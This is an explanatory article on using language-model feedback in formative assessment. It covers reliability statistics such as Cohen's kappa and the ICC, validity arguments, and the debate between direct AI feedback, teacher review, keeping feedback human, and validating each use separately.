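# AI-generated feedback for formative assessment: reliability, validity and teacher oversight

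## How AI feedback is made and how it is judged

Formative assessment means gathering evidence of learning while it is under way, to change what the student or teacher does next. For example, a science teacher might read a class's draft explanations on Tuesday and reteach one idea on Wednesday. Summative assessment means judging what students have learned at the end, usually for a grade or certificate. Much of the work of formative assessment is writing comments, which large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do in seconds. AI feedback means comments that a language model writes on a student's work, with or without a score.

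The main attraction of AI feedback is that it saves time. A teacher with five classes of thirty has 150 drafts to read, and by the time comments come back two weeks later, the class has moved on. But a fast comment can be wrong, and a correct one can still be useless to the student, so accuracy and usefulness need separate checks.

### Formative and summative assessment

The terms "formative" and "summative" were first used in the evaluation of school programmes. According to Bennett's *Formative assessment* (2011), Michael Scriven used "summative" in 1967 for judging a programme's overall value and "formative" for helping to improve it. Benjamin Bloom applied the distinction to students two years later.

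Most researchers now start from the definition in *Developing the theory of formative assessment* (Black and Wiliam, 2009). Under this definition, classroom practice is formative to the extent that teachers, classmates or the students themselves draw out evidence of what students have achieved, interpret it and use it to decide what to do next, so that the decisions are "likely to be better, or better founded" than they would otherwise have been. Evidence that a teacher collects but never uses does not count. The definition does not require proof that learning improved, because that would mean knowing what would have happened without the assessment, and because sensible teaching sometimes fails anyway.

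Brookhart and DePascale (2025), in *Assessment to Inform Teaching and Learning*, find that no definition of formative assessment has become authoritative. Some require only that a process supply information about student thinking, while others require a measurable improvement. Black and Wiliam's definition falls between these. Under it, an AI-generated comment that nobody acts on is not formative, however accurate.

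Formative feedback should answer three questions for the student, which Hattie and Timperley (2007) give in *The Power of Feedback* as "Where am I going?", "How am I going?" and "Where to next?" They call the answers feed up, feed back and feed forward. Suppose a twelve-year-old is asked to explain why a puddle dries up on a cool day and writes that the sun heats the water until it boils away. The goal is to explain evaporation, in which the faster particles leave the surface at any temperature. The student is right that heat matters but wrong that the water must boil. A good next step might be to ask how a puddle at 12°C could boil when water needs 100°C. A tick or a mark out of five would only partly answer the second question and would not answer the other two.

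Whether an assessment is formative or summative depends on what people need from the result, not on whether it is a quiz or an exam. Bennett points out that a well-made final exam can also show a teacher what to teach differently next year, and that a term of formative work gives a teacher a fair impression of what each student can do. A grade has to mean the same thing for every student because other people will compare grades, while a formative judgement has to describe one student's thinking well enough for somebody to choose the next step. Brookhart and DePascale say that measuring achievement is not the main goal of formative assessment, and cite descriptive evidence that teachers who are expert in it read student work more for how the student is thinking than for how correct the answer is.

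### From student work to comment

Computers judged student writing long before language models existed. In 1966 Ellis Batten Page argued that a computer could score essays, and by 1968 he had published results from a working program, Project Essay Grade. It cost too much to run on the computers of the day, and he set the work aside for about two decades. The idea returned as a commercial product in the 1990s, and Educational Testing Service, the American testing organisation, put its e-rater program to commercial use in 1999. The method had hardly changed. Developers took essays that people had already scored, measured surface features such as length or the number of subordinate clauses, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human score. Critics showed that deliberate gibberish could earn high marks, and in 2013 thousands of people signed a petition against machine scoring in high-stakes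 tests. The GMAT, the entrance exam for business schools, used a scoring program as a second rater beside a human. Educational Testing Service also sold a classroom service that returned comments along with the score, a direct forerunner of AI feedback.

A language model generates feedback by continuing a prompt, the text it is given. It does not need a set of scored essays for each new task, but the prompt must contain all the information it uses about the student and the assignment. Making AI feedback therefore begins with someone assembling the prompt.

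The prompt usually contains the task as the student saw it, the rubric (a list of criteria, with descriptions of performance, against which to judge the work), the student's work, and instructions about what to produce. In *A Practical Guide for Supporting Formative Assessment and Feedback Using Generative AI*, Prompiengchai, Narreddy and Joordens (2025) give a template for a programming class that shows how specific these instructions can be. It tells the model to act as a coach on efficient algorithms, marks off the student's script with brackets, and states the goal of having the student explore other strategies. It then asks for two strategies, each with a reason of two or three sentences, and forbids finished code. A second version adds a worked example of the feedback wanted. Practitioners call prompting without examples zero-shot and prompting with examples one-shot or few-shot. Examples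 often help, though Prompiengchai and colleagues caution that they do not always.

Next the model judges the work. In a careful design, it takes the criteria one at a time and records a verdict on each, with the words in the student's work that support it. For the puddle, one criterion might be "explains that evaporation happens below boiling point", with the verdict "not met" and the phrase "until it boils away" as evidence. Many prompts, including the programming template, skip this step and ask directly for a comment. That may be fine for casual use, but without recorded verdicts nobody can count how often the model and a teacher agree.

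The model drafts the comment from its verdicts, and the same verdict can lead to very different comments. Hattie and Timperley distinguish four levels of feedback: the task ("puddles do not boil"), the process behind it ("check your explanation against the temperature in the question"), the student's regulation of their own work ("how could you test whether this explanation is right?") and the student as a person ("you're a natural scientist"). They find feedback about the student as a person the least useful because it contains hardly any information about the work. If the prompt does not specify a level, the model determines it.

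In the final step, direct feedback goes to the student without a teacher reading it first, while teacher-reviewed feedback goes to a teacher or teaching assistant, who can accept, edit or reject it before the student sees it. People disagree sharply about which approach is right, and some oppose both.

Errors can enter at each of these steps. The rubric may be vague, or the software may have cut off the end of a long essay. The model may misjudge a criterion or cite words the student never wrote to support a verdict. It may also judge correctly and then draft a comment that contradicts the verdict. Because a language model ordinarily picks each word from a range of likely ones, the same prompt can produce a different result on a second run. Prompiengchai and colleagues suggest generating several responses for that reason. This is reasonable advice for a teacher choosing among drafts, but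 a student who receives feedback directly from the model normally sees only one response.

### Role-play, search and explanation

*Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (Sadler, 1989) limits its theory of formative assessment to work that people judge on multiple criteria. The theory is less useful when an answer is simply correct or incorrect. Role-play, search and explanation are all judged on multiple criteria, so comments on them matter a lot but are hard to check. The three tasks differ in what the student produces that someone can judge.

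In a role-play task, the student acts a part in a conversation and is assessed on it. A medical student might interview a patient with chest pain, played by an actor or a chatbot, and be assessed with a rubric that includes whether they explored the patient's worries. The evidence is a transcript, or a recording if they spoke aloud. A transcript shows that the student asked "is anything worrying you?" but not whether they were looking at the patient. What the simulated patient says also affects the evidence. If the patient mentions a fear of dying right away, the student has no chance to show they can draw it out.

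In a search task, the student looks for information, judges the sources and writes an answer from them. For example, a fifteen-year-old might have to find out whether energy drinks are safe for teenagers. If the software kept a log, the evidence consists of the search terms, the pages the student opened, how long each stayed open, which sources the student used in the answer, and the answer itself. The log is detailed but doesn't show the student's reasons. A student who closed a drinks company's page after eight seconds may have realised that the company had an interest in the answer, or may just have been bored. Without a log, the model has only the finished answer and its references, so its account of how the student searched is a guess.

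An explanation task, such as the puddle question, asks students to say in their own words why something is so, with evidence or reasoning. The written answer is all the task asks for, but it is incomplete evidence of the student's understanding, which is what the teacher wants to know about. A student who understands evaporation well may write about it badly, especially in a second language.

### Measuring agreement

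Reliability is the degree to which an assessment gives the same result when something irrelevant changes, such as the day or the rater. For AI feedback, the word covers both run-to-run consistency and expert agreement. Run-to-run consistency is how closely a system's judgements match when it is shown the same work again. Expert agreement is how closely its judgements match those of qualified people. People often confuse the two, but a system can be perfectly consistent and wrong every time.

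The simplest measure of either is the percentage of cases on which two judgements match, and it is misleading. Suppose that a teacher and an AI system each judge 100 explanations on one criterion, with these results:

| | AI: met | AI: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: met | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Teacher: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers out of 100, which sounds respectable. But both say "met" 80% of the time, and two judges who handed out verdicts at random at those rates would often agree by luck. Both would say "met" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and "not met" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement with nobody reading a word. Cohen's kappa removes this luck. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that there could have been:

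kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The system therefore achieved a bit over a third of the possible improvement over chance. A system that marked every answer "met" would also agree with this teacher on 80 answers, but its kappa would be 0.

The AI passed 10 of the 20 answers in the table that the teacher judged inadequate. This matters more to a teacher than the kappa, because half of the students whom formative feedback is meant to help would be told their work was fine. Studies that report only overall agreement leave out this figure, which is worth looking for.

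Kappa depends on the pass rate as well as on how often the judges agree. If the class had been weaker, with both judges saying "met" for 40 answers and "not met" for 40, and disagreeing on 20 as before, agreement would still be 80%. But chance agreement would fall to 50%, and kappa would rise to 0.6 even though the system had made as many mistakes. So kappas from classes with very different pass rates are not directly comparable, and a fairly low kappa on a criterion that nearly everyone meets may be less of a problem than it looks.

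Many rubrics have more than two levels, so some disagreements are worse than others. Quadratic weighted kappa accounts for this by weighting each disagreement by the square of its distance. On a four-level rubric, a miss of two levels counts four times as much as a miss of one, and a miss of three levels counts nine times as much. The statistic is 1 minus the total weighted disagreement observed divided by the total expected by chance. With only two levels, it equals unweighted kappa (1 − 0.20/0.32 = 0.375). Weighted kappa suits essay scores, where being a point out is routine. On a short rubric, it can make a system look better than it is, because frequent one-level errors still receive substantial partial credit, and one level may be the difference between "revise this" and "move on".

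For scores on a longer scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between pieces of work rather than from raters or runs. If the variance between pieces of work is 4 and the variance from raters and noise is 1, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.8. Readers need to know which version of the ICC is reported. The consistency version ignores a constant difference in severity, while the absolute-agreement version counts it. If a teacher gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a system gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is about 0.77. The ICC for a single judgement also differs from the ICC for the average of several. If one run of a system has an ICC of 0.6, the average of three runs will have an ICC of about 0.82, but this higher figure applies only when students receive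 the average of three runs.

These statistics don't show who is right when a teacher and a system disagree. Teachers also disagree with each other. On scales of roughly four to six points, expert raters give exactly the same score to between 53% and 81% of essays, though their scores are almost always within a point. So a system's agreement with one teacher means little unless we know how well a second teacher agrees with the first. Current models' results on these measures vary with the task.

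### The validity argument

Agreement on a verdict is not enough reason to give the feedback to students. Testing specialists also consider validity, which is whether the evidence supports how people interpret and use a result. On this view, a test is valid only for particular interpretations and uses. A spelling quiz may support a decision about next week's word list but be useless as evidence of intelligence.

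The standard way to organise the evidence comes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature explained how to collect validity evidence much better than how to choose the evidence a particular case needed. He proposed writing out the intended interpretation as a step-by-step argument, so that each step shows what has to be tested. His later version has four steps: scoring a performance, generalising to similar performances, extrapolating to real-world skill, and deciding what to do. He designed these with test scores in mind. *A General Framework for the Validation of Embedded Formative Assessment* adapts the approach to formative work and splits the argument into a part about interpreting scores and a part about using them.

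A validity argument for AI feedback consists of five claims: the judgement is repeatable, it is correct, it covers the intended skill, the comment is usable, and the student learns from it. The argument needs evidence for each claim, for one stated purpose. Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for the failure of another. For example, a kappa of 0.9 with expert teachers does not help if students cannot understand the comments.

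Repeatability comes first because a verdict that changes between runs cannot be reliably right. The wording can vary. Two good teachers would write different comments on the puddle answer, but they should agree that it does not show a firm grasp of evaporation.

Researchers usually check whether AI feedback is right by comparing it with the judgments of qualified people. According to Bennett, different observers should draw similar conclusions about a student from the same evidence, and those conclusions should agree with a more thorough look, such as a targeted test or several other sources of information. Researchers mostly check agreement between observers because it takes less work. Checking against further evidence is the stronger test, since a teacher and a model reading the same paragraph may both mistake a clumsy sentence for a misunderstanding.

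A system can score well even when its rubric leaves out important parts of the student's work, because rubrics tend to favour what is easy to see. A role-play rubric may check for an empathetic phrase, which a student can learn to recite. A search rubric may end up judging only the written answer, because the system has no record of the search. Black and Wiliam draw on earlier work that distinguishes evaluative listening, which attends to whether an answer is correct, from interpretive listening, which attends to what the answer reveals about the student's thinking. A system that issues "met" and "not met" is doing evaluative listening, and high agreement with teachers who ticked the same boxes shows only that the system and the teachers evaluated the work alike. Prompiengchai and colleagues make a related criticism that research on AI feedback often measures accuracy and coherence without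 separating feedback on the task from feedback on process or self-regulation.

Brookhart and DePascale summarise a 2013 review of why university students often do not act on feedback. The comments may contain nothing a student can use, or their authoritative tone may be unhelpful. Some students have no strategy for acting on feedback and only make a mental note for next time, and some do not understand the academic vocabulary. Illegible handwriting was also surprisingly common, a problem that AI feedback solves. Brookhart and DePascale also report that students do better when feedback comes without a grade, but plenty of software displays a score and loses that benefit.

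The last claim, that the student learns, is the one that people most often assume. An effect size expresses the difference between two groups' averages in units of the spread of scores. Hattie and Timperley put the average effect of feedback across a dozen meta-analyses at 0.79, about twice the typical effect of other influences in schools. The most careful of those meta-analyses, by Kluger and DeNisi in 1996, found a much smaller effect. Hattie and Timperley give its average as 0.38, with 32% of effects negative, while Bennett gives 0.41 and 38%. Either way, in about a third of comparisons the people who got feedback did worse than those who got none or got something else. The average effect was 0.03 for very complex tasks, against 0.55 for simple ones. Many of the studies took place outside classrooms, so the figure for complex tasks does not apply directly to a role-play or a written explanation,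 but it is a reason to be less confident that feedback on such tasks works by default.

Revision gain is improvement in the work that received the feedback, while learning gain is improvement on new work done later without the feedback. A student who rewrites the puddle answer as the comment suggested has made a revision gain but may not understand evaporation any better. Brookhart and DePascale note that most of the studies in the well-known feedback reviews measured current performance, not long-term learning. Kluger and DeNisi found no effect on transfer to other tasks, and Bennett quotes their verdict that evidence for a learning effect was "minimal at best".

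Bennett distinguishes a validity argument from an efficacy argument. A validity argument, in his narrower sense, supports the conclusions about students and the adjustments that follow from them. An efficacy argument supports the claim that learning improves as a result, and it logically includes the validity argument. The distinction is useful for reading research on AI feedback because studies tend to address one or the other. Comparing a model's verdicts with teachers' verdicts does not measure learning. If students improve in a trial of AI feedback, that is only weak evidence that the comments were correct, since students may improve simply because they went back to the work.

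It would be unfair to apply this demanding standard to machines alone. Brookhart and DePascale know of no current studies of the quality of the quizzes and performance tasks that teachers make for themselves, outside research projects. They also find that teachers infrequently use assessment information to give formative feedback. Without a flawed AI comment, a student would sometimes get an excellent comment from a teacher and sometimes get none.

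### What a wrong comment costs

A wrong grade is hard to undo because it goes on a record, which people who have never met the student use to make decisions about courses or jobs. The course is over, so no further evidence comes in to correct it. A wrong formative comment can be corrected within days, when the student hands in more work. Bennett argues that, in general, people can tolerate more uncertainty, and even some bias, when a misjudgement has small consequences and they can reverse the decision. Brookhart and DePascale describe the teacher in a formative classroom as testing a hypothesis about the student and revising it as new information comes in.

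This is a good argument, and defenders of AI feedback reasonably rely on it, but errors can still do harm. Bennett's own example concerns the causes behind a mistake. The student who wrote that the puddle "boils away" may have used the wrong word while knowing the right one, may believe that water becomes vapour only by boiling, or may not yet have been taught about evaporation. A slip needs a word in the margin, a misconception may need a good deal of patient work, and a gap in knowledge needs teaching. A model that sees only the sentence has to guess which of these it is, and a wrong guess sends the student to work on a problem they do not have. A teacher would also have to guess from the sentence, but can ask the student.

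The two kinds of error also differ in how much they harm students. In the table of 100 explanations, the AI faulted 10 answers that the teacher thought fine. Those students lose some time and perhaps some confidence, though a few will see that the comment is mistaken. The AI also marked 10 weak answers as "met", which does more harm because those students have no reason to look again and carry the misunderstanding into the next topic.

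Mistakes can also affect some students more than others. Bennett describes a student still learning English who makes errors in a mathematics problem because they misread the question, and whose teacher treats the errors as mathematical. A model can make the same mistake, and it will probably do so for every such student in every class that uses the system, whereas one teacher's blind spot affects only that teacher's students. Because the error recurs for the same students, it does not average out over a term of formative work as scattered errors tend to.

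Most importantly, the argument from reversibility assumes that someone will notice a mistake and correct it. In the classroom that Bennett, and Black and Wiliam, have in mind, a teacher who misjudges a student on Tuesday sees the same student on Thursday and notices the mistake. When AI feedback goes directly to students, the only person in a position to notice may be the student, who is still learning the material.

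## Four views of how AI feedback should be used

A student may be the only person who sees a wrong AI comment, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some accept the risk for practice work, because the usual alternative is no comment. Some want a teacher to check every comment before the student sees it. Others object to handing feedback over to AI even when the comments are right. Measurement specialists tend to find the question too general, and ask which task, rubric and model are involved.

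The four views overlap. Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology at the University of Surrey, leads the argument for keeping feedback human, but she also co-wrote a report that sets out much of the case for teacher review, and she sees some uses for AI. Nearly everyone in the debate is thinking of universities, where a lecturer may have hundreds of students, so not all of the arguments apply to primary schools.

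### Give it to students directly

The case for direct feedback starts from how little feedback students get now. Lindsay, Rodda and colleagues (2026) write in *The Dimensions of Abundance in AI-Generated Feedback* that students in higher education usually get one round of comments, from one member of staff, weeks after handing in their work. They cite national surveys in Australia and the United States in which students were less satisfied with feedback than with other parts of their teaching. They argue that researchers already know fairly well what good feedback looks like, but that universities cannot produce enough of it for large classes.

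Lindsay and colleagues compare AI feedback to electricity or running water. They mainly argue that teachers have built their habits around a shortage of feedback, often without noticing. Teachers comment on work that counts towards a grade because they don't have time to read the rest. If another comment costs almost nothing, that reason no longer holds.

On their account, AI feedback can be abundant in four ways. Students can ask for as many comments as they like (volume), at any hour or halfway through a draft (availability). They can also choose what the comments cover, such as the structure of an argument (relevance), and their language or tone (character). In one study, Chinese-speaking students of German could discuss their essays with ChatGPT in Chinese, German or English. In another, students used a friendly AI coach and a "cranky, contrarian" AI reviewer, then designed their own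 ideal tutors.

People who hold this view argue that AI feedback should often be compared with no feedback at all. If the student with the puddle question wrote a first attempt at home on a Sunday, a teacher would never see it, but the student could learn from a model within seconds that water boils at 100°C and try again before Monday's lesson. Lindsay and colleagues expect feedback on practice exercises and outside projects to become a common part of university study, although none of the studies they reviewed covered it. Some students also find it easier to ask a machine. One praised ChatGPT as a black box "in which our shames are hidden".

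Supporters of direct feedback accept that models make mistakes. Lindsay and colleagues argue that feedback works when students make sense of it, so even partly unreliable comments can help students who have learned to judge them. In one study, six graduate students used AI to revise their research proposals and rejected about half of its suggestions. Other studies describe students who trust their teachers so much that they never question a correction, and Lindsay and colleagues wonder whether AI's reputation for making mistakes might lead students to read more critically. That is plausible for graduate students working in their own field, but much less so for a twelve-year-old who does not yet know what evaporation is.

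Most of the 83 studies in their review used AI for something less ambitious. Twenty-four aimed to do the same job with less staff time, and only 12 gave students much influence over the feedback they got. In 22 studies, including more than a third of those aimed at saving staff time, the feedback was not abundant in any of the four ways. Few studies measured how well students learned. Lindsay and colleagues say that abundance "has no intrinsic value" and that teachers may sensibly choose to limit it.

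Researchers who work with schools worry that students will become dependent on feedback. In Teacher magazine's *Expert insights*, Fabienne van der Kleij of the Australian Council for Educational Research warns that students who rely on other people's feedback may not learn to judge their own work, and says that less feedback sometimes makes a student think harder. Students also tend to make superficial changes when they revise their writing, and she expects tools that rewrite it for them to make this worse. A 2015 meta-analysis she led found that immediate feedback may suit simple learning, such as checking whether an answer is correct, while delayed feedback may be better for understanding concepts.

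### Let AI draft and the teacher decide

In June 2025, fifty researchers met at Marbach Castle in Germany to discuss the future of feedback. *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026) reports that they saw great promise in AI but considered human oversight "indispensable". They hoped that one system could combine methods previously found in separate tools, such as the step-by-step hints of tutoring software and the tracking of student engagement.

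The participants thought that teachers should help create the feedback, not only review it, and that the time AI saves on routine marking should go towards helping students use the comments. The argument about saved time fails if a school uses that time to give each teacher another class.

Teachers and models tend to comment on different things, which is a reason to combine their feedback. In a 2024 study described by Lindsay and colleagues, Dai and colleagues compared human and AI comments on students' project proposals. The human markers often left out whole kinds of feedback, probably for lack of time, and the AI systems covered more of them. The markers agreed with the vast majority of the AI comments on points they had not raised. In a study by Zou and colleagues, students preferred human comments on their language and AI comments on their organisation. Jiang found in a writing class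 that feedback from teachers and AI together gave better results than feedback from either alone.

A model can also check a teacher's feedback. Villagrán and colleagues used one to analyse the comments that physiotherapy instructors had written on videos of their students. The most common omission was a plan for improving.

The other main reason is that someone should be responsible for the comment. In a study of university writing, a student complained of not knowing whether the professor agreed with the AI's feedback. Once a teacher has approved a comment, the student knows that the teacher stands behind it and whom to ask if it seems wrong.

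It matters whether the model or the human marker assesses the work first. Grandel and colleagues had a model check programming assignments before a human marker graded them, which saved time and kept a person accountable. But a marker who starts from the model's judgement may overlook whatever the model overlooked, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A contributor to Times Higher Education proposed a pilot that reverses the order. Markers grade and comment as usual, the AI adds points to the feedback for students who opt in, and the marker checks the additions. This protects the marker's independent judgement but takes longer than ordinary marking, so it gives up the time savings that are the main attraction of AI feedback.

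Organisers of a trial of AI marking tools similarly concluded that oversight works best when the workflow gives educators a clear role in shaping and checking the feedback, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds*. They also thought AI feedback was more useful in formative work than in summative work, where the mark matters most. *Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Quality, Relevance and Usability of Generative AI* (Yu and Evans, 2025) suggests that schools choosing software ask whether teachers can review and edit the feedback before students see it.

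The weak point of having teachers check AI comments is time. Checking 150 comments at one minute each takes two and a half hours, and a minute is not long enough to read most drafts, let alone notice what a comment has missed.

### Keep feedback a human exchange

Copeland (2026), a quality assurance manager at Hult International Business School in London, acknowledges how much work marking takes in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*. In Copeland's example, fifty economics students each write 1,500 words. An instructor who reads every essay once and writes 200 words on each reads and writes a total of 85,000 words for a single assignment, nearly the length of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Instructors are understandably tempted by the AI feedback buttons that now come with their software.

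Copeland argues that students lose access to the instructor's expertise when a model drafts the feedback and the instructor barely looks at it. That expertise, applied to their own work through feedback, is a large part of what students came to university for. Many students also distrust AI as a grader and miss the personal touch in its comments, so they may think less of a university that relies on it. Copeland asks for caution and does not propose a ban.

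Unlike the argument about expertise, Winstone's argument does not weaken as models get better at economics. In *The care-full craft of feedback in an age of generative AI* (2026), Winstone, Gravett and colleagues treat feedback as a process in which a student encounters information, makes sense of it and decides what to do. The written comment is one part of that process. On this view, using AI to produce more comments faster returns to an older idea of feedback as something teachers deliver, which Winstone says researchers have argued against for about twenty years. She told Times Higher Education, in *Academics risk 'losing craft of feedback' if outsourced to AI* (2026), that the process also includes conversations in class, a chat in the corridor, and a teacher's thoughts about the person they are writing for. She doubts that AI could ever replicate all this, and calls the productivity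 gains a "false economy".

The paper rests on four values, which Moore (2026) summarises in the podcast episode *Future of Feedback in the Age of GenAI*. Feedback should be trustworthy, build relationships and help students make meaning, and teachers should treat it as a professional craft. The authors cite studies in which students trusted feedback more when they believed a person had written it. Students' trust in AI grew slowly and fell quickly, and they forgave its errors less readily than a person's. The authors concede that asking a machine can feel safer than asking a lecturer, but they think students gain from learning to deal with feedback from people, partly because they will have to do it at work.

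Teachers also lose information about their students, and this may be the part of the argument that matters most for formative assessment. Winstone says that marking is one of her main ways of finding out where her students are struggling. Black and Wiliam's definition includes the teacher among the people who use the evidence. A science teacher who reads thirty answers about puddles learns that half the class thinks puddles boil, and can change Wednesday's lesson. If a model reads them instead, the teacher learns only what the software reports. Supporters of AI feedback reply that software can report a lot. Meyer and colleagues suggest dashboards that show teachers how students are using their feedback, and van der Kleij lists insight into patterns of learning as an opportunity. Whether a summary is as good as reading the work probably depends on whether the teacher already knows what to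 look for.

Winstone also worries that lecturers who stop writing feedback will stop getting better at it. This creates a problem for teacher review, because reviewers need to be skilled at giving feedback and reviewing does little to build that skill.

Winstone, Gravett, Noble and their co-authors had already published ten principles in *Manifesto for feedback in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2025), after a meeting in Copenhagen that year. They hold that feedback can be uncomfortable, that attempts to save time risk reducing its value, and that more feedback is not necessarily better for learning. The last point directly answers the idea of abundance. They also say that a student who thinks about a comment and decides not to act on it has still taken part in feedback, so the number of accepted suggestions would be a poor measure of success.

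These arguments still allow some uses of AI. Winstone thinks AI could pull together the comments a student has received over a whole degree, which no single lecturer sees. The paper's summary in the University of Surrey's *AI could undermine meaningful learning unless feedback stays rooted in connection* includes a role for AI as a low-pressure place to try out ideas. Watkins, in *The Dangers of using AI to Grade*, calls reading and responding to another person's words intrinsically human, but also allows for thoughtful uses of AI in feedback.

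A reader who commented on the Times Higher Education article argued that students can paste their essays into the same software themselves. If so, a lecturer who only passes on a model's comments adds nothing. But supporters of direct feedback could argue that, since students will get AI comments whatever their lecturers decide, they might as well get good ones.

### Judge each use separately

Measurement researchers ask what evidence supports a particular use. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) explain this approach in the most detail in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*. They work at Educational Testing Service and write about scoring answers in standardised tests, where the stakes are higher than in a classroom, but much of their reasoning applies to any system that judges student work.

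Older scoring programs predicted human scores from features of the writing that experts had chosen to match the rubric. Anyone who doubted a score could examine the features, their weights and the quality of the human ratings. A language model that receives only a rubric and an essay doesn't provide this evidence. Unless developers train it further on human ratings, nothing explicitly connects its score to the judgement of qualified people, and nobody can easily explain how it reached the score.

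Casabianca and colleagues want more evidence for language models than for the older programs. Developers should explain why they chose the model and record the prompts they tried, because small changes in wording can greatly change the output. Even the order of tasks in a prompt can matter. Developers should also test whether scores stay the same over time, have experts read answers at every score level, compare results across groups of students, and check whether the model's stated reasoning fits the skill being tested. Models still need fresh checks after extra training, because tuning for one task may make them worse at another.

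Evidence about one use of a system does not automatically transfer to another. Suppose a school tests a system on the puddle question in March and finds that it agrees well with two science teachers. In April, a teacher uses it on explanations of why metal feels colder than wood. In June, the vendor replaces the model, and in September, the science department adds a criterion about evidence to the rubric. The March result is encouraging, but it does not establish that the system works in any of the later cases.

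Other researchers apply the same logic, which comes from Kane, closer to the classroom. *An Argument-Based Framework for Validating Formative Assessment in the Classroom* extends his approach to assessment during lessons, and *Evaluating the role of AI in writing assessment development* (2026) sets out the validity evidence needed for using AI to develop and score writing assessments. Yu and Evans suggest that schools buying software ask whether the company shares evidence, "not just claims", that its feedback is consistent and helps students learn.

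A testing company can afford to validate a question that a million people will answer, but a teacher who sets a new task every week cannot run a study of the AI feedback on each one. Brookhart and DePascale observed that hardly anyone checks the quality of the quizzes teachers write. Bennett's point that people can tolerate more uncertainty when mistakes are small and reversible suggests a lighter check for formative work, perhaps a teacher comparing their own verdicts with the model's on a sample of answers. How light the check can be depends on how much a system's performance varies between tasks. If it varies little, requiring new evidence for every task is wasteful.

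This approach can be combined with the others, although they compete with each other. A school that judged each use separately might send comments on programming exercises directly to students, have a teacher review comments on science explanations, and hold the discussion after a difficult role-play without AI.

### What two reviews of the research found

Two recent reviews looked at how well AI feedback follows the principles of good feedback. *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment* (Yu, 2025) synthesises 33 earlier reviews, and Yu worked on it with Carla Evans at the Center for Assessment, an American organisation. Most of the studies in those earlier reviews came from higher education. Yu coded how the reviews described the feedback's context (such as its timing), content and attributes.

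Reviewers often used words such as "immediate", "personalized" and "high-quality" but rarely defined them. "Personalized" often meant only that the model responded to what the student had typed, not that it took account of what the student already knew. Reviewers praised speed without asking whether an immediate comment suited the learner or the task, and they said little about what the comments contained. Lindsay and colleagues found the same problem in their own 83 studies, where authors often advertised personalisation in the introduction and never returned to it.

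Yu also found complaints about quality. Models misread students' answers, applied criteria that did not exist, or described structures that were not in the work. Compared with trained raters or rule-based tools such as Grammarly, ChatGPT often failed to identify the most important problem and gave students too many comments. Weaker language learners could find the comments too complex or too generic to use, and students who were less aware of their own thinking tended to adopt suggestions passively.

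According to Yu, researchers had paid little attention to accuracy because the standard frameworks for good feedback do not list it separately. They were written on the assumption that feedback came from a teacher who knew the subject. Yu argues that nobody should judge whether AI feedback is effective before establishing that it is right, so Yu and Evans put accuracy first among their ten criteria. A conference version of the work, *Evaluating GenAI Feedback in Classroom Assessment*, adds that "human in the loop" should mean equipping people to evaluate AI feedback and respond to it.

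A review of reviews is good evidence about how researchers have written about AI feedback, but much weaker evidence about how often the feedback is bad, because it does not examine the comments directly.

In *When technological momentum overshadows pedagogical alignment*, Çallı and Er (2026) reviewed 103 empirical studies of AI-generated formative feedback in higher education from 2020 to 2025. Most treated AI as a supplementary assistant that would make feedback quicker and easier to provide at scale. Studies frequently reported that students liked the feedback and that feedback-related outcomes improved. But researchers often judged the quality of the feedback indirectly, mostly through short interventions and students' perceptions. The studies used learning theory unevenly and often gave instructors only a supervisory role, which is less than the researchers at Marbach wanted for them.

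Çallı and Er conclude that the long-term value of AI feedback depends less on technical sophistication alone than on how well the teaching aims, the system's design and the way people work with it fit together. Both reviews cover research up to 2025, and current models are much stronger than those studied, so Yu's examples of misreading and invention may overstate how often such errors happen now. The criticism of the research methods applies whichever model is used, because a survey of whether students liked their feedback provides little evidence of learning, however good the feedback was.

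### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values. If feedback matters partly because one person pays attention to another, researchers can't settle whether a model should write it by measuring the model's accuracy. But each view also depends on facts that researchers can check.

Repeatability matters most for direct feedback, because the student normally sees only one run. A teacher who knows the class may notice an odd result. Casabianca and colleagues would want repeatability tested for each system and again after each change.

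Accuracy probably varies by task. Of the 83 studies that Lindsay and colleagues reviewed, 32 concerned foreign languages and 16 programming, where students produce short texts and automated feedback was already common. Accurate feedback in those subjects is limited evidence that AI can accurately assess how a student interviews a patient or judges a website. If models are about equally accurate on all tasks, there is much less reason to judge each use separately.

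Supporters of direct feedback and their critics also make different predictions about learning. *Algorithmic feedback vs. human feedback* (Peñaranda, 2026) gave 126 undergraduates in biology, chemistry and calculus either AI or instructor feedback on a draft. The AI feedback was much faster and longer, but the instructors' feedback was more accurate and was associated with larger revision gains and higher scores on a transfer task. Critics can cite this as evidence that quality matters more than quantity. Supporters can answer that the instructors in the study had time to comment, and that most practice work has no such instructor. To settle this, researchers would also need to compare AI feedback with no feedback and test students later on new work.

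Both sides appeal to fairness. Lindsay and colleagues hope that cheap feedback will give students in large classes what only a few get now, while Winstone's team fears that some students will benefit more than others and that gaps will widen. Both could be right if every student gains access but stronger students make better use of it. On trust, many students clearly prefer feedback from a human, but it is less clear that this preference changes what they do. Meyer and colleagues report a lack of evidence that students' perceptions of feedback predict how much they engage with it or improve.

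The case for teacher review depends on teachers catching mistakes in less time than they would need to write the comments themselves. If teachers approve nearly everything, students get what the model wrote, but later. Students may be worse off than with feedback straight from the model, because they are more likely to believe a wrong comment that a teacher has approved.

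## Whether the same work gets the same judgement twice

When researchers have given several recent models the same work more than once, the verdicts have often been quite stable, though a stable verdict is not necessarily a good one.

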